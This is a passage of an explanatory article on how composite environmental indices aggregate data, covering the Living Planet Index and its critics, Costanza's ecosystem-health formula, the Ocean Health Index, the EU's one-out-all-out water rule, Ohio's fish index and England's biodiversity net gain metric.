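Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean of the ratios. The last averaging step is easy to check against the new edition. Wang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the declines as 85 per cent in fresh water, 69 per cent on land and 59 per cent at sea. These declines leave 0.15, 0.31 and 0.41 of the 1970 level, and the cube root of their product is 0.27, a decline of 73 per cent.

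### Two populations of 100

If two populations start at 100 animals each, and one falls to 10 while the other rises to 190, there are still 200 animals in total. But the ratios of final to starting size are 0.1 and 1.9, and the square root of their product is 0.44, so the index would show a 56 per cent decline. In base-10 logarithms, the first population contributes −1 and the second only +0.28.

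To cancel the fall, the second population would have to grow tenfold, to 1,000. The index would then show no change, although the total number of animals had risen from 200 to 1,010. Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022) give both examples in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, and argue that the geometric mean gives too gloomy a picture to anyone who reads it as a count of animals.

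The average can also understate a decline when populations differ in size. Tanzania had 3,795 black rhinos in 1980 and 160 in 2017, while Botswana's rose from 30 to 50. Together the two countries lost 95 per cent of their rhinos, but Our World in Data calculates that the geometric mean fell by 74 per cent, because Botswana's small herd counts as much as Tanzania's large one.

The geometric mean is still a defensible choice, because it treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite. A simple total would stay the same if one species doubled while another, equally numerous, died out. An AI benchmark for human flourishing uses the geometric mean, as does UNDP's Human Development Index. But the geometric mean is highly sensitive to very low values, so in the Living Planet Index a few collapses can outweigh many modest gains.

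### A few collapses

If nine populations stay the same and a tenth falls by 99 per cent, the arithmetic mean of the changes is a 10 per cent decline and the geometric mean is a 37 per cent decline. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in real data on 14,700 populations, whose index had fallen by more than half since 1970. When they removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines (2.4 per cent of the data), the index rose slightly. When they instead removed the 2.4 per cent that had grown fastest, the decline deepened to 71 per cent.

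Removing only the worst declines will raise any average, so this test shows that the index is sensitive to extreme cases, not that the overall decline is false. The report now tests the index by removing extremes at both ends. In the 2026 edition, according to Our World in Data, removing the most extreme 2.5 or 5 per cent of populations changes the result by a few percentage points, and removing 10 per cent reduces the decline from 73 to 64 per cent.

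Leung and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that sorts the populations in each of 57 groups into a main cluster and, where the data support one, a small cluster of extreme declines or increases. About 1 per cent of populations fell into clusters of extreme decline and 0.4 per cent into clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6 per cent showed almost no average trend, equivalent to a loss of 1.7 per cent over 50 years. That average still included three groups, all in the Indo-Pacific, that were clearly in steep decline across most of their populations, and seven more that probably were. Four of those seven were groups of reptiles or amphibians.

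*Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues, 2022) replied that the method would also fail to detect global warming in temperature records, or the trends in continental bird counts. If so, the finding of "no average trend" may partly reflect the method's low sensitivity. But the finding about extremes doesn't depend on the model, since simply deleting the extremes is enough to show it.

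### Noise

Random fluctuations could also make an index fall. *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, published by Buschke, Hagan and colleagues in 2021, simulated sets of 500 populations that rose or fell each year with equal probability. Their average size stayed the same, but the index fell by as much as 8 per cent over 50 years. A rise from 100 to 110 multiplies a population by 1.1 and a fall from 100 to 90 multiplies it by 0.9, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. Each such pair lowers the index slightly, and chaining carries the loss into later years.

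The effect was small when Buschke and colleagues repeated the exercise with the starting sizes in the real database. Random swings of 5 per cent a year produced a decline of 4.9 per cent by 2016, compared with 64 per cent in the public data. They found a larger distortion in a second test, which kept the first and last value of every real series but shuffled the order of the changes in between. Shuffling should not affect the index's final value, but it rose from 0.36 to 0.46. They attributed this to the smoothing curves, which are inaccurate at the ends of noisy series. They still considered the decline substantial.

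Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, defend the index against the first of these tests. In that test, the sizes of the simulated populations drift apart, so many become rare and all would eventually die out. An index of proportional change ought to fall under those conditions. When Toszogyova and colleagues simulated populations that fluctuated around a steady size, the index stayed level.

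Miscounting can create a false trend when an index takes the geometric mean of population ratios. Suppose a population always has three animals. Two surveys both start with a correct count of three, but their next counts are five and one. The ratios of the second count to the first are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter although the population hasn't changed.

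The fall in this example depends on the first count being correct. If surveyors are just as likely to err the first time, some series will run from five to three and others from one to three, and together those raise the index exactly enough to cancel the fall. A lasting bias requires first counts to differ systematically from later ones. They may well do so, since ecologists tend to start with populations that are already established. Series with few records do decline more. In the 2024 analysis, leaving out those with fewer than ten records reduced the global decline by 26 percentage points. But rarely counted animals may also be the ones doing worst, and nobody has managed to separate the two explanations.

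### Zeros

Suppose surveyors find 20 newts in each of three years and none in the fourth. Adding 1 per cent of the mean non-zero count, or 0.2, to every year's count changes the series to 20.2, 20.2, 20.2 and 0.2, a hundredfold fall. If nine other populations stay the same, the geometric mean drops by 37 per cent in that year. If the keepers had added 0.1 per cent instead, the same counts would produce a 50 per cent drop. The cap on yearly change limits the drop to 21 per cent, but the keepers accept that the cap is also arbitrary.

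These errors would cancel out if zeros were as common at the start of a series as at the end, but they are less common at the start because people rarely begin counting a species where it is absent. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the index ended at 52 per cent of its 1970 level instead of 33 per cent. They don't deny that extinctions matter, but they argue that extinction and decline are different processes, and that researchers should measure extinction separately because an index made of ratios cannot handle it.

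McRae and colleagues object that zeros at the end of a series may well be local extinctions, which a wildlife index should include. They also found that the critics had switched off the cap and had split series at any zero in the middle, which left more series too short to meet the critics' own length requirement. Their recalculation, on nearly the same data, shows how much each choice matters.

| Treatment of the data | Decline, 1970 to 2016 |
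|---|---|
| Keepers' treatment of zeros and sparse series | 62% |
| Zeros removed, series cut at zeros, no cap | 36% |
| The same, without series of fewer than five records | 16% |
| The same again, with the cap restored | 27% |
| Zeros treated as missing, series left whole, cap on, at least five records | 28% |

Every version shows a decline, but the largest figure is almost four times the smallest. Restoring the cap and leaving the series whole closes only part of the gap, so the critics' changes to the official method do not explain most of the disagreement.

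Some of the people who maintain the Living Planet Index have since helped produce evidence that supports its critics. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues simulated stable populations, then added the gaps and zeros found in the real database. Deleting values to match the gaps made almost no difference, but inserting the zeros was enough to make stable populations appear to decline. The simulation cannot establish whether the real zeros were extinctions or poor surveys, but it shows how much the index's trend depends on the answer.

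### One viper

Chaining gives the earliest years extra influence, because a fall in 1975 lowers every later value. The 1970s also have the least data. Toszogyova and colleagues found that from 1974 to 1977, one declining population of the common viper represented all the land reptiles and amphibians of Europe, northern Asia and North Africa. Removing those four records changed the region's final index value from 0.83, a decline of 17 per cent, to 1.72, an increase of 72 per cent.

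A simplified example shows how so little data can have such a large effect. Suppose a region's index gives equal weight to birds, mammals, and reptiles and amphibians combined, and the only population tracked in the third group is one of vipers. If the vipers fall to an eighth of their original number while birds and mammals hold steady, the index halves, because the cube root of 1/8 is 1/2. It will then stay at half of what it would otherwise have been, even if ecologists add a thousand healthy lizard populations to the data in 1980.

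The keepers reply that they test for such populations by recalculating the index without each one, and that they had already excluded this viper. They say they removed it in 2020, while the critics say the removal came after the preprint of the critics' paper. Both sides agree that the viper does not affect the current index. Even by the critics' calculation, it had deepened the decline for all land animals by only 3.3 points.

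The index's maintainers can better defend the global figure, which they recalculated from four starting years. The average decline was 2.5 per cent a year from 1970, 2.7 from 1980, 2.8 from 1990 and 2.5 from 2000. If a few unlucky populations in the 1970s had caused the global decline, it would have disappeared with later starting years. A few populations could still distort the regional and national versions, where one group may depend on two or three series.

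### Why the keepers use weights and keep poor data

The database holds far more about some animals than others. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) counted 492 of North America's 725 bird species in it, but only 18 of sub-Saharan Africa's 2,480 reptile and amphibian species. Without weights, the well-studied animals would largely determine the result. The people who maintain the index therefore weight each group by the number of species it contains, so that a region with many species counts for more even if they are little studied.

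Between 1970 and 2012 the index fell by 58 per cent with these weights and by 20 per cent without them. On land, the weights turned a 15 per cent rise into a 38 per cent fall. Treating species equally is easier to defend than treating data sets equally, but it makes the index depend heavily on sparse records from the tropics.

That is also why the keepers won't discard short series. They said doing so would replace one bias with another. The critics' filters would remove 18 per cent of the land populations from Europe and northern Asia, but 79 per cent of those from Central and South America, the region with the most weight in the land index. Excluding series with only two records would also delete evidence of declines among 42 African bird species.

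Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova replied that each of the keepers' decisions can be justified, but all the disputed ones push the index down. They consider this unsuitable for an index meant to give a balanced picture, and would rather study the spread of trends across whole series. They accept that they cannot say whether real declines are milder than the index suggests. In a revised reply of March 2026, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, the keepers write that they have no benchmark for checking the global trend.

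An AI alignment researcher at the critics' institute in Prague retold the case on the forum LessWrong as a warning about statistics, and remarked that anyone designing such an index from scratch would probably make many of the same choices. *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* lists indices of wetland area and linguistic diversity that were also produced with the keepers' code.

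### Half the populations, 73 per cent

The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that exactly half of the populations declined, 43 per cent increased and 7 per cent were stable. This is consistent with an average decline of 73 per cent because the share of populations that decline doesn't measure how far they fall. If 50 of 100 equally weighted populations fall by 96 per cent, 43 double and 7 stay the same, the geometric mean of their final sizes relative to their initial sizes is 0.27, a 73 per cent decline.

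The real falls need not be so steep, because the weights can deepen the decline in the index. Suppose 80 of the 100 populations live in well-studied regions and hold steady, while the 20 in the tropics shrink by 85 per cent. An unweighted index falls by 32 per cent, but one that gives the tropics 70 per cent of the weight falls by 73 per cent. The project's own website, Living Planet Index, gives the same two reasons: the declines are larger than the increases, and some of the declines occur where the weights are high.

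Comparing editions can also suggest a false trend because, as Ritchie explains, the keepers recalculate the whole index back to 1970 each time, with new populations in it. The reported decline was 69 per cent in 2022 and 73 per cent in both 2024 and 2026, which could be misread as a sudden drop followed by a pause. Between 2022 and 2024 the keepers also dropped non-native species, and for 2026 they added 38 per cent more African species.

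Short series still affect the result more than extreme ones. Our World in Data reports that removing populations with less than ten years of data reduces the 2026 decline from 73 to 40 per cent. There is no neutral way to choose between the two figures, though even an average fall of 40 per cent in about half a century would be alarming.

A fault in the index doesn't show that wildlife is doing well. Ecologists rarely survey a forest before farmers clear it, and seldom return to record which animals have gone, so the index may miss some of the worst losses. In 2017 McRae and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the database's land sites were in protected areas, whereas a representative sample of the world's land would have had 13 per cent. Other gaps may make the index overstate the decline. *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, a plain-language account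 of the 2024 critique, points out that people had hunted many species heavily before 1970, and some have been recovering since.

Puurtinen and colleagues think the index badly misleads people about the number of animals, but they note that the Red List assessments, which do not use its method, show a rising risk of extinction for mammals, birds, amphibians, reef-building corals and cycads.

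## What do ecosystem-health scores hide, and when do they work?

The Living Planet Index averages only one kind of thing, the change in animal populations. A score for the health of a whole lake or forest has to combine things as different as plant growth, the variety of species and the speed of recovery from a drought. The ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed a formula for this in 1992:

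H = V × O × R

H is health. V is vigour, or how active the system is, which an ecologist might measure as a year's plant growth. O is organisation, a number from 0 to 1 that reflects the diversity of species and the connections among them. R is resilience, also from 0 to 1. Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, measures resilience as the greatest stress a system can withstand without flipping into a new state, divided by the time it needs to recover. He arrived at the three components by surveying what people in many fields mean by a system that works well, and he intended the formula to apply to cells and economies too. An economy's vigour, for instance, would be its gross national product.

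Because the formula multiplies its three components, a system that almost entirely lacks one of them scores close to zero. Costanza's example of low resilience is a forest that has grown too dense because people kept putting out fires. It may be productive and highly organised, but it is liable to collapse.

Fertiliser pollution is a harder case. Costanza expects it to lower the score, because the extra growth of algae usually comes with a larger loss of organisation and resilience. An imaginary lake with a vigour of 100, an organisation of 0.8 and a resilience of 0.7 scores 56. If farm runoff triples the growth and cuts both of the other numbers to 0.4, the score falls to 48. But if the growth quadruples instead, the score rises to 64, and the polluted lake counts as healthier than the clean one. Organisation and resilience cannot exceed 1, but vigour has no upper limit, so enough algae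 can offset almost any loss in the other two.

Costanza wanted a definition of this kind because the usual alternative, returning a place to its state before people disturbed it, often has no clear meaning. By one account, the first Australians wiped out many large plant-eating animals, and a dense woodland that did not burn gave way to an open one that they burned almost every year. The open woodland lasted 10,000 years. Anyone restoring the land today has to choose between the dense woodland and the open one, and Costanza argues that they cannot choose on scientific grounds alone.

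### Suter's critique

The toxicologist Glenn Suter attacked the whole idea of ecosystem health in *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993). He wrote it because the aimless use of the term frustrated him, according to *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor* (Soderlund, 2013), an interview on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blog.

One objection is that ecosystems, as Suter wrote, "do not have properties of organisms such as health". A doctor can recognise a healthy patient because human bodies share a plan and keep their temperature and blood chemistry within narrow limits. Ecosystems have no shared plan and no equivalent of a normal body temperature. A lake that silts up and becomes a marsh and then a meadow has not fallen ill, and someone who wants the lake back is expressing a preference.

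The other part concerns the arithmetic. Nobody can observe an ecosystem's health, so its advocates have to construct it from unlike measurements, and the result has no meaningful units. The imaginary lake's 56 would be grams of plant growth multiplied by two fractions, which isn't an amount of health. A manager who sees only that the score fell from 56 to 48 cannot tell whether to tackle sewage, overfishing or a new dam. Nobody can predict the score well, either. Toxicologists can estimate how much a dose of copper will reduce trout survival, but no experiment gives them the effect of copper on H. Suter wanted scientists to report how fish, plants and insects respond, so that managers could diagnose causes and compare remedies.

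These arguments are independent. Renaming the score "ecosystem condition" would avoid the first, but the second applies to any index that combines unlike things, including the Human Development Index.

The defenders mostly answered the first objection. Costanza agrees that ecosystems are not organisms and that a direct analogy with the body is a mistake. But he argues that ecosystems and organisms are both complex living systems with many properties in common, and that a broader idea of health can cover both. He also agrees that health is a value judgement and not a scientific fact, but considers this an advantage because environmental decisions always serve some goal. Rapport, in *Ecosystem Health*, found it ironic that ecologists were among the idea's most hostile critics.

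Some of the defenders' own remarks support Suter's argument about the arithmetic. Costanza and Mageau (1999) point out that blood pressure is a useful indicator for the heart but meaningless for skin or teeth, and that nobody can work out the state of an organism by adding up the states of its parts. They took this as a reason to look for a more comprehensive definition of health, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt a single score.

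A better answer came from biologists who monitor rivers. *Biological Monitoring* traces some of Suter's distrust to older diversity indexes, whose statistical and biological flaws had given the word "index" a bad name. Yoder and Rankin (1999), in *Biological Criteria for Water Resource Management*, argue that people have to condense raw data somehow before they can use them, and that the complaint about lost information assumes nobody looks at the measurements behind the score. That reply is fair for a biologist who has the field sheets, but weaker for a minister who reads only the score.

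### How much compensation?

Suter's complaint that good components can hide bad ones applies to some formulas much more than others. One general formula includes the three aggregation rules already described and everything in between:

score = (Σ w_i x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x_i is the value of component i, w_i is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score is the weighted average of the components after each is raised to the power ρ, with that average then raised to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Costanza's product is the cube of the equally weighted geometric mean, so it ranks ecosystems in the same order as that mean.

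The choice of ρ also sets the rate of exchange. For each point lost from component j, if the loss is very small, component i has to gain this many points to keep the score level:

(w_j ÷ w_i) × (x_i ÷ x_j)^(1−ρ)

State B from the earlier example, with 95 for health, 85 for income and 10 for clean water, shows how fast this rate changes.

| ρ | Rule | State B's score | Points of income needed per point of water lost |
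|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 54.4 | 2.9 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 43.2 | 8.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 72 |
| towards −∞ | Minimum | 10 | no amount is enough |

State A scored 60 on everything, so its overall score is 60 for any ρ. State B scores higher than A only if ρ is above about 0.8. Choosing ρ, like choosing the weights, is a value judgement.

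A badly chosen rule for combining measurements into one water-quality score can cause two errors, which index designers call eclipsing and ambiguity. Eclipsing occurs when the overall score looks acceptable because good components hide a bad one. Ambiguity occurs when the overall score looks bad although every component is acceptable. Suppose two pollutants are each scored so that 100 is the legal limit. If one is at 130 and the other at 20, their average is 75, which hides the breach. If both are at 60 and the designer adds them up, the total is 120, which looks like a breach although both pollutants are within their limits. Grading the river by its worse pollutant avoids both errors, provided that the measurements are exact.

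### The ocean at 65 or 52

The Ocean Health Index shows with real data how much the rule for combining scores can matter. Halpern, Doney and colleagues (2012) scored every coastal country on ten goals, including clean waters, biodiversity, tourism and coastal livelihoods. The first global score was 60 out of 100, and country scores ranged from 36 to 86. The index is an arithmetic mean, so a gain in tourism can fully offset a loss of biodiversity.

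In *How healthy is the human-ocean system?*, Rickels, Quaas and Visbeck (2014) recalculated the updated index for 220 countries and islands, letting high scores compensate less for low ones. They measured compensation by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. They had no single correct value for σ, so they drew 10,000 values at random between 0 and 1 and averaged the results.

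Limiting compensation lowered the global score for 2013 from 65 to 52. It lowers the score of any place that scores unevenly across goals, so the drop is not evidence that the ocean is in worse condition. The changes in country rankings are more informative. Greenland dropped about 118 places and Russia about 107, while Peru rose about 88 and Indonesia about 78. Between 2012 and 2013, 29 countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa, improved by the arithmetic mean but declined once compensation was limited. Another 21, including Canada and Australia, did the opposite. The aggregation rule therefore determined whether the score rose or fell for nearly a quarter of the countries.

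The stricter rules also produced some odd results. Europa Island, a French possession near Madagascar, scored 0 for "sense of place", and the remote Amsterdam and Saint Paul islands scored 2 for food production. All of these islands were healthier by the arithmetic mean than the Falkland Islands, whose lowest goal score was 34. When high scores could do little to offset low ones, the French islands' overall scores fell to zero or close to it. But these islands have no permanent residents, so a low score for food may mean only that hardly anyone fishes there. A single zero also reduces the geometric mean to zero, which affected 21 countries in 2013. Rickels and colleagues had to leave out the goals with zero scores to rank those countries. The Living Planet Index has a similar problem with zero counts.

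The index's makers defend letting a high score on one goal fully offset a low score on another. *Ocean Health Index*, an announcement from UC Santa Barbara, one of the universities involved, compares the ten goals to a diversified portfolio of shares, in which many different combinations can do well. The comparison is reasonable for tourism and fishing jobs, since a coastal community can live on either, but much less so for biodiversity, because tourism income can't bring back a lost species. Rickels and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest first combining the goals that can replace one another, under a rule that readily lets high scores offset low ones, and then combining the groups under a stricter rule. They also suggest a minimum level for essential goals, which designers could try in AI welfare objectives as well.

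### One out, all out

The European Union's Water Framework Directive requires rivers, lakes and coastal waters to reach good status both ecologically and chemically. The European Commission's *Water Framework Directive* page describes it as Europe's main water law since 2000. Assessors grade each water body on separate elements, such as fish, algae, bottom-dwelling animals and individual pollutants, and the worst element sets the overall grade. This rule, called one-out-all-out, is the strictest way to combine the grades. If a river's algae and insects are in excellent condition but its fish are only moderate, the river is graded moderate and fails.

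This rule prevents any component from being eclipsed, but measurements are never exact, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of elements. Suppose a river is good on all ten elements, and each assessment has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a failure. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, so the river has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly failing overall. With twenty elements the chance is 64 per cent. To reduce the overall risk to 5 per cent with ten elements, assessors would have to cut the error rate for each one to about 0.5 per cent.

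The rule rarely passes a river that should fail. If one of the ten elements is truly bad, the river passes only when assessors misjudge that element and get the other nine right, which happens about 3 per cent of the time at the same error rate. In real rivers, one wet summer can upset several measurements at once, and errors that occur together make the false-alarm rate lower than 40 per cent. Even so, the rule still misses fewer problems at the expense of more false alarms. It also discourages governments from monitoring more elements, because a country that monitors many will tend to look worse than one that monitors few.

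The rule also hides progress. A river that fails on eight elements and recovers on seven of them keeps its failing grade, so a government may spend heavily on sewage works and see no change in the grade. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) acknowledges that old, widespread contamination by mercury and similar pollutants masks some improvements in chemical status. In 2021, 40 per cent of surface waters had good or high ecological status and 38 per cent had good chemical status. According to EU Monitor, the deadline for all surface waters to reach good status is 2027.

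The rule survives because it makes governments deal with every kind of damage. A dam can keep salmon out of a river without harming the algae, and an average would let clean chemistry make up for the missing fish. Lawmakers wrote in the 2026 preamble that the principle should stay, and that governments therefore have to pursue good status for each element. Grading by the worst element alone would still let the others decline unnoticed until they were just as bad. The law addresses this with a separate ban on deterioration, which the EU's Court of Justice has applied to single elements even where the overall grade stays the same.

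In September 2025, the European Parliament and national governments agreed on the first major change to this system in years. The resulting directive entered into force in May 2026, and governments have until December 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the lists of pollutants affecting surface waters and groundwater*. The directive keeps the one-out-all-out rule, so the worst element still sets the grade. It also adds EU-wide indicators of progress that will show the condition of each element separately but cannot change the grade. Countries will have to publish new biological data every three years and new chemical data every two, while the official grades will still appear every six.

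Other parts of the directive will change the grades themselves. It adds pollutants, including some PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. Each addition gives rivers another way to fail, although governments have until 2039 to meet the new standards. The directive also moves pollutants of regional concern from the ecological grade to the chemical one. Some rivers may therefore get a better ecological grade, and others a worse chemical grade, without any change in the water. Lawmakers anticipated part of this and specified that the move alone does not count as deterioration.

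They also loosened the ban on deterioration. A project may now cause temporary damage if the effect is undetectable after one year, or after three years for living things. Under certain conditions, builders and port authorities may move polluted water or sediment into another water body that already fails the standards for most of the same substances. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, objects to both exemptions in *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards*. Further loosening may follow. In December 2025 the Commission announced a targeted revision of the Water Framework Directive to speed up the supply of critical raw materials, and it consulted on it in spring 2026.

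### Fish in Ohio

American regulators once judged rivers mainly by their chemistry. The Clean Water Act of 1972 set the goal of restoring the "biological integrity" of the country's waters, but agencies found it easier to measure pollutants and assume that fish would do well if the water was clean. In 1981 the biologist James Karr proposed measuring the fish instead. His Index of Biotic Integrity combines twelve metrics from one sample of a stream's fish, including the number of native species and the shares of fish that tolerate pollution, are top predators, or have disease or deformities.

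Each metric scores 5, 3 or 1, depending on how close it is to what biologists find in the least damaged streams of the same region. In Ohio's medium-sized streams, for example, a sample scores 5 if omnivores make up less than 19 per cent of the fish, 3 if they make up 19 to 34 per cent, and 1 if they make up more. Omnivores tend to take over when more specialised food disappears. The index is the sum of the 12 scores, so it runs from 12 to 60.

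Yoder and Rankin report that Ohio compared biological surveys with chemical tests on 645 stretches of stream and river. The surveys found damage in 49.8 per cent of the stretches where chemical tests had found none. The reverse happened in only 2.8 per cent of stretches. Chemical tests cannot detect a straightened channel, a bed smothered in silt or a pollutant nobody thought to test for, but fish respond to all of them. Nationally, 25 of the 58 states and territories that reported on habitat damage said it affected none of their river miles, which Yoder and Rankin found hard to believe.

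In 1986 Ohio reported that 9 per cent of its stream miles failed the standards, and in 1988 it reported 44 per cent. The figure rose because the state had begun to apply numerical biological standards, but anyone comparing the two reports without knowing this would have concluded that the rivers had collapsed in two years.

Yoder and Rankin helped build Ohio's programme, so they are not neutral. But federal auditors also reviewed it, and they judged in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Ohio's Water Quality Program* that biological surveys made the state's assessments more accurate than those of other states. Between 1980 and 1991 Columbus improved its sewage treatment, and the fish and invertebrate indices rose, as expected, along 40 miles of the Scioto River downstream. At 1,160 sites across Ohio that biologists surveyed both before and after 1988, the average fish score rose from 32.2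 to 36.2. The state had not chosen those sites at random, so the average may not represent all its streams. The programme is still running, and Ohio EPA has collected more than 28,300 fish samples. WYSO (2023) reported that in a later survey of the state's large rivers, only the Mohican had declined significantly.

The index's arithmetic does little to explain this success. Because the index is a sum, high scores on some metrics can fully offset low scores on others. A stream could score 1 for diseased fish and 5 on the other eleven metrics, and its total of 56 would be well above the 48 that Ohio required for an exceptional stream on the Scioto. This may seldom matter, partly because damage to a stream tends to lower several metrics together. Why the index works isn't settled, however. *A general theory of multimetric indices and their properties* (2012) set out to explain such indices because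 researchers were still unsure why they can be effective.

Ohio also limited compensation where it could do the most harm. The state calculates one index for invertebrates and two for fish, and a site fully meets the standard only if every index that applies to it passes. Ohio also calculated an average of the three indices for summaries, but the legal decision does not depend on it. A site with fish scores of 50 out of 60 and 10 out of 12 and a poor invertebrate score of 12 out of 60 would average 62 out of 100 and still fail. The state therefore adds up closely related measurements within each group of animals but applies one-out-all-out between groups, with few enough tests to keep false alarms manageable.

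The comparison with real streams also gives the numbers a meaning that Costanza's H lacks. Ohio took its standards from more than 350 reference sites, divided them among five natural regions and wrote separate versions of the fish index for small streams, medium streams and rivers large enough to need a boat. Biologists resample a tenth of the reference sites every year and review the standards about once a decade. The reference sites are the least damaged available rather than pristine, so the method cannot show how much every stream in a region had already lost before sampling began.

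An index fails when its reference is wrong. Wisconsin's cold-water streams naturally hold few fish species. Damage brought in more species, and Karr's original index scored this as an improvement. The biologist John Lyons and a colleague had to build a separate index for those streams. *Assemblage-based biomonitoring of freshwater ecosystem health via multimetric indices*, a critical review, finds that many indices now in use around the world did not come from rigorous study designs.

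When a stream scored low, Ohio's biologists looked for the cause in the separate metrics, the water chemistry, the condition of the banks and the list of nearby discharges. This answers much of Suter's complaint about hidden causes. The people who planned a survey also counted the fish and wrote the report. The score was difficult to exploit because the state's own staff did the sampling, and a polluter could not offset dead fish in one river with extra healthy fish in another.

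## What happened when habitat scores became tradable?

Biodiversity offsetting permits the kind of trade that Ohio's river standards ruled out. A biodiversity offset is a habitat gain in one place that counts as compensation for a loss in another. A company that wants to build on a meadow might pay a farmer a few miles away to turn a wheat field into meadow. At least 37 countries have mandatory offset policies and another 64 allow voluntary offsets, as Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) report in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*.

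No two meadows are the same, so the buyer, the seller and the planning officer need a way to agree that the gain is as large as the loss. Hectares would be the simplest unit, but like forest area they take no account of quality. Comparing full lists of species would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't settle how much of one species makes up for the loss of another. Many schemes therefore multiply the area of a habitat by scores for its quality. The result is a unit that people can trade even when the habitats are quite different.

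England has one of the most ambitious of these schemes. Since February 2024, most developments that need planning permission have had to deliver a biodiversity net gain of at least 10 per cent and maintain it for at least 30 years. Developers can create the habitat on the building site, buy units from a landowner elsewhere or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government. *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of the English metric in Sweden, Singapore, India and several other countries.

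### A meadow in units

Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs last updated in June 2026, explains how assessors score each patch of habitat:

units = hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness reflects how rare a habitat type is and how many species depend on it. The scores are 0 for sealed ground, 2 for low, 4 for medium, 6 for high and 8 for very high distinctiveness. Condition compares the patch with the best state for its type, from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance adds as much as 15 per cent for habitat that suits local priorities for nature.

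Suppose a builder wants to build on one hectare of meadow of medium distinctiveness and in moderate condition. The meadow is worth 1 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 units, so the builder has to provide 8.8 units. A farmer nearby offers to turn arable land, worth 2 units per hectare, into the same kind of meadow in good condition. The new meadow would be worth 4 × 3 = 12 units per hectare if it existed today.

The new meadow doesn't exist yet, so the metric reduces its value in three ways. It applies one discount if the habitat is difficult to create, another if it is far from the building site, and a third, of 3.5 per cent a year, for the time the habitat needs to reach its target condition. If the new meadow is easy to create, close by and ready in ten years, only the time discount applies. This multiplies the 12 units by 0.965 to the power of 10, or 0.70, which leaves 8.4. Subtracting the 2 units of arable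 land gives a gain of 6.4 per hectare, so the builder has to pay for about 1.4 hectares of new meadow to replace one. If the local nature strategy marks the field for new meadow, the 15 per cent uplift reduces this to about 1.15 hectares.

Trading rules limit which units can replace which. Developers must replace a high-distinctiveness habitat with the same type. They can replace a medium-distinctiveness habitat with another medium one of the same broad kind, such as grassland, or with any habitat in a higher band. They can replace a low-distinctiveness habitat with any habitat in the same band or above. Ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats are outside the calculation, and planners have to agree compensation for them case by case. Developers must also achieve separate 10 per cent gains in area habitats, hedgerows and watercourses, so new hedges cannot offset a lost stream. Similar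 like-for-like rules might also suit welfare objectives for AI.

But the trading rules apply only up to no net loss. The builder has to find the first 8 units in grassland of medium distinctiveness or something better, and the last 0.8 can come from any area habitat.

The rules also let a developer replace a large, low-quality field with a small, high-quality one. Four hectares of poor, heavily farmed grassland are worth 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 units, the same as one hectare of the meadow. Defra says in the guide that proposals should aim to maintain the extent of habitat, but the metric doesn't enforce a minimum size. Defra also describes units as a proxy for biodiversity and warns users against treating the metric as a substitute for expert ecological advice.

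### Beetles, birds and butterflies

Ecologists can test whether a unit is a good proxy by scoring a field and then counting what lives in it. Duffus and colleagues did this in 2022 and 2023 on 36 patches of grassland and arable land in Oxfordshire and two neighbouring counties. They scored each patch by the official method, then sank plastic cups into the soil to catch beetles, spiders, woodlice and other ground-dwelling animals. In the second year they identified species from DNA.

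A patch's quality score was not reliably related to the number of animals or species found there. The strongest evidence of a relationship was for the number of animals in May 2023, but a pattern at least that strong would appear about 6 per cent of the time if there were no real relationship. The figure was 32 per cent for June and 88 per cent for August. Some grasslands of low or medium distinctiveness had more animals and species than some in the top band. The traps also caught seven nationally scarce species, which were about as likely to turn up in low-scoring patches as in high-scoring ones.

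The sample was small, and Duffus and colleagues accept that it couldn't reliably detect a weak relationship, but argue that planners use the metric one site at a time, so the differences it records should be visible even in a few sites. This is a fair reply where scores are far apart. A hay meadow in the top band and in good condition scores 24 units per hectare, twelve times as much as poor farmed grassland, and a difference that large should be reflected in the beetles found there. The study is less informative about flying insects, which pitfall traps are not designed to catch.

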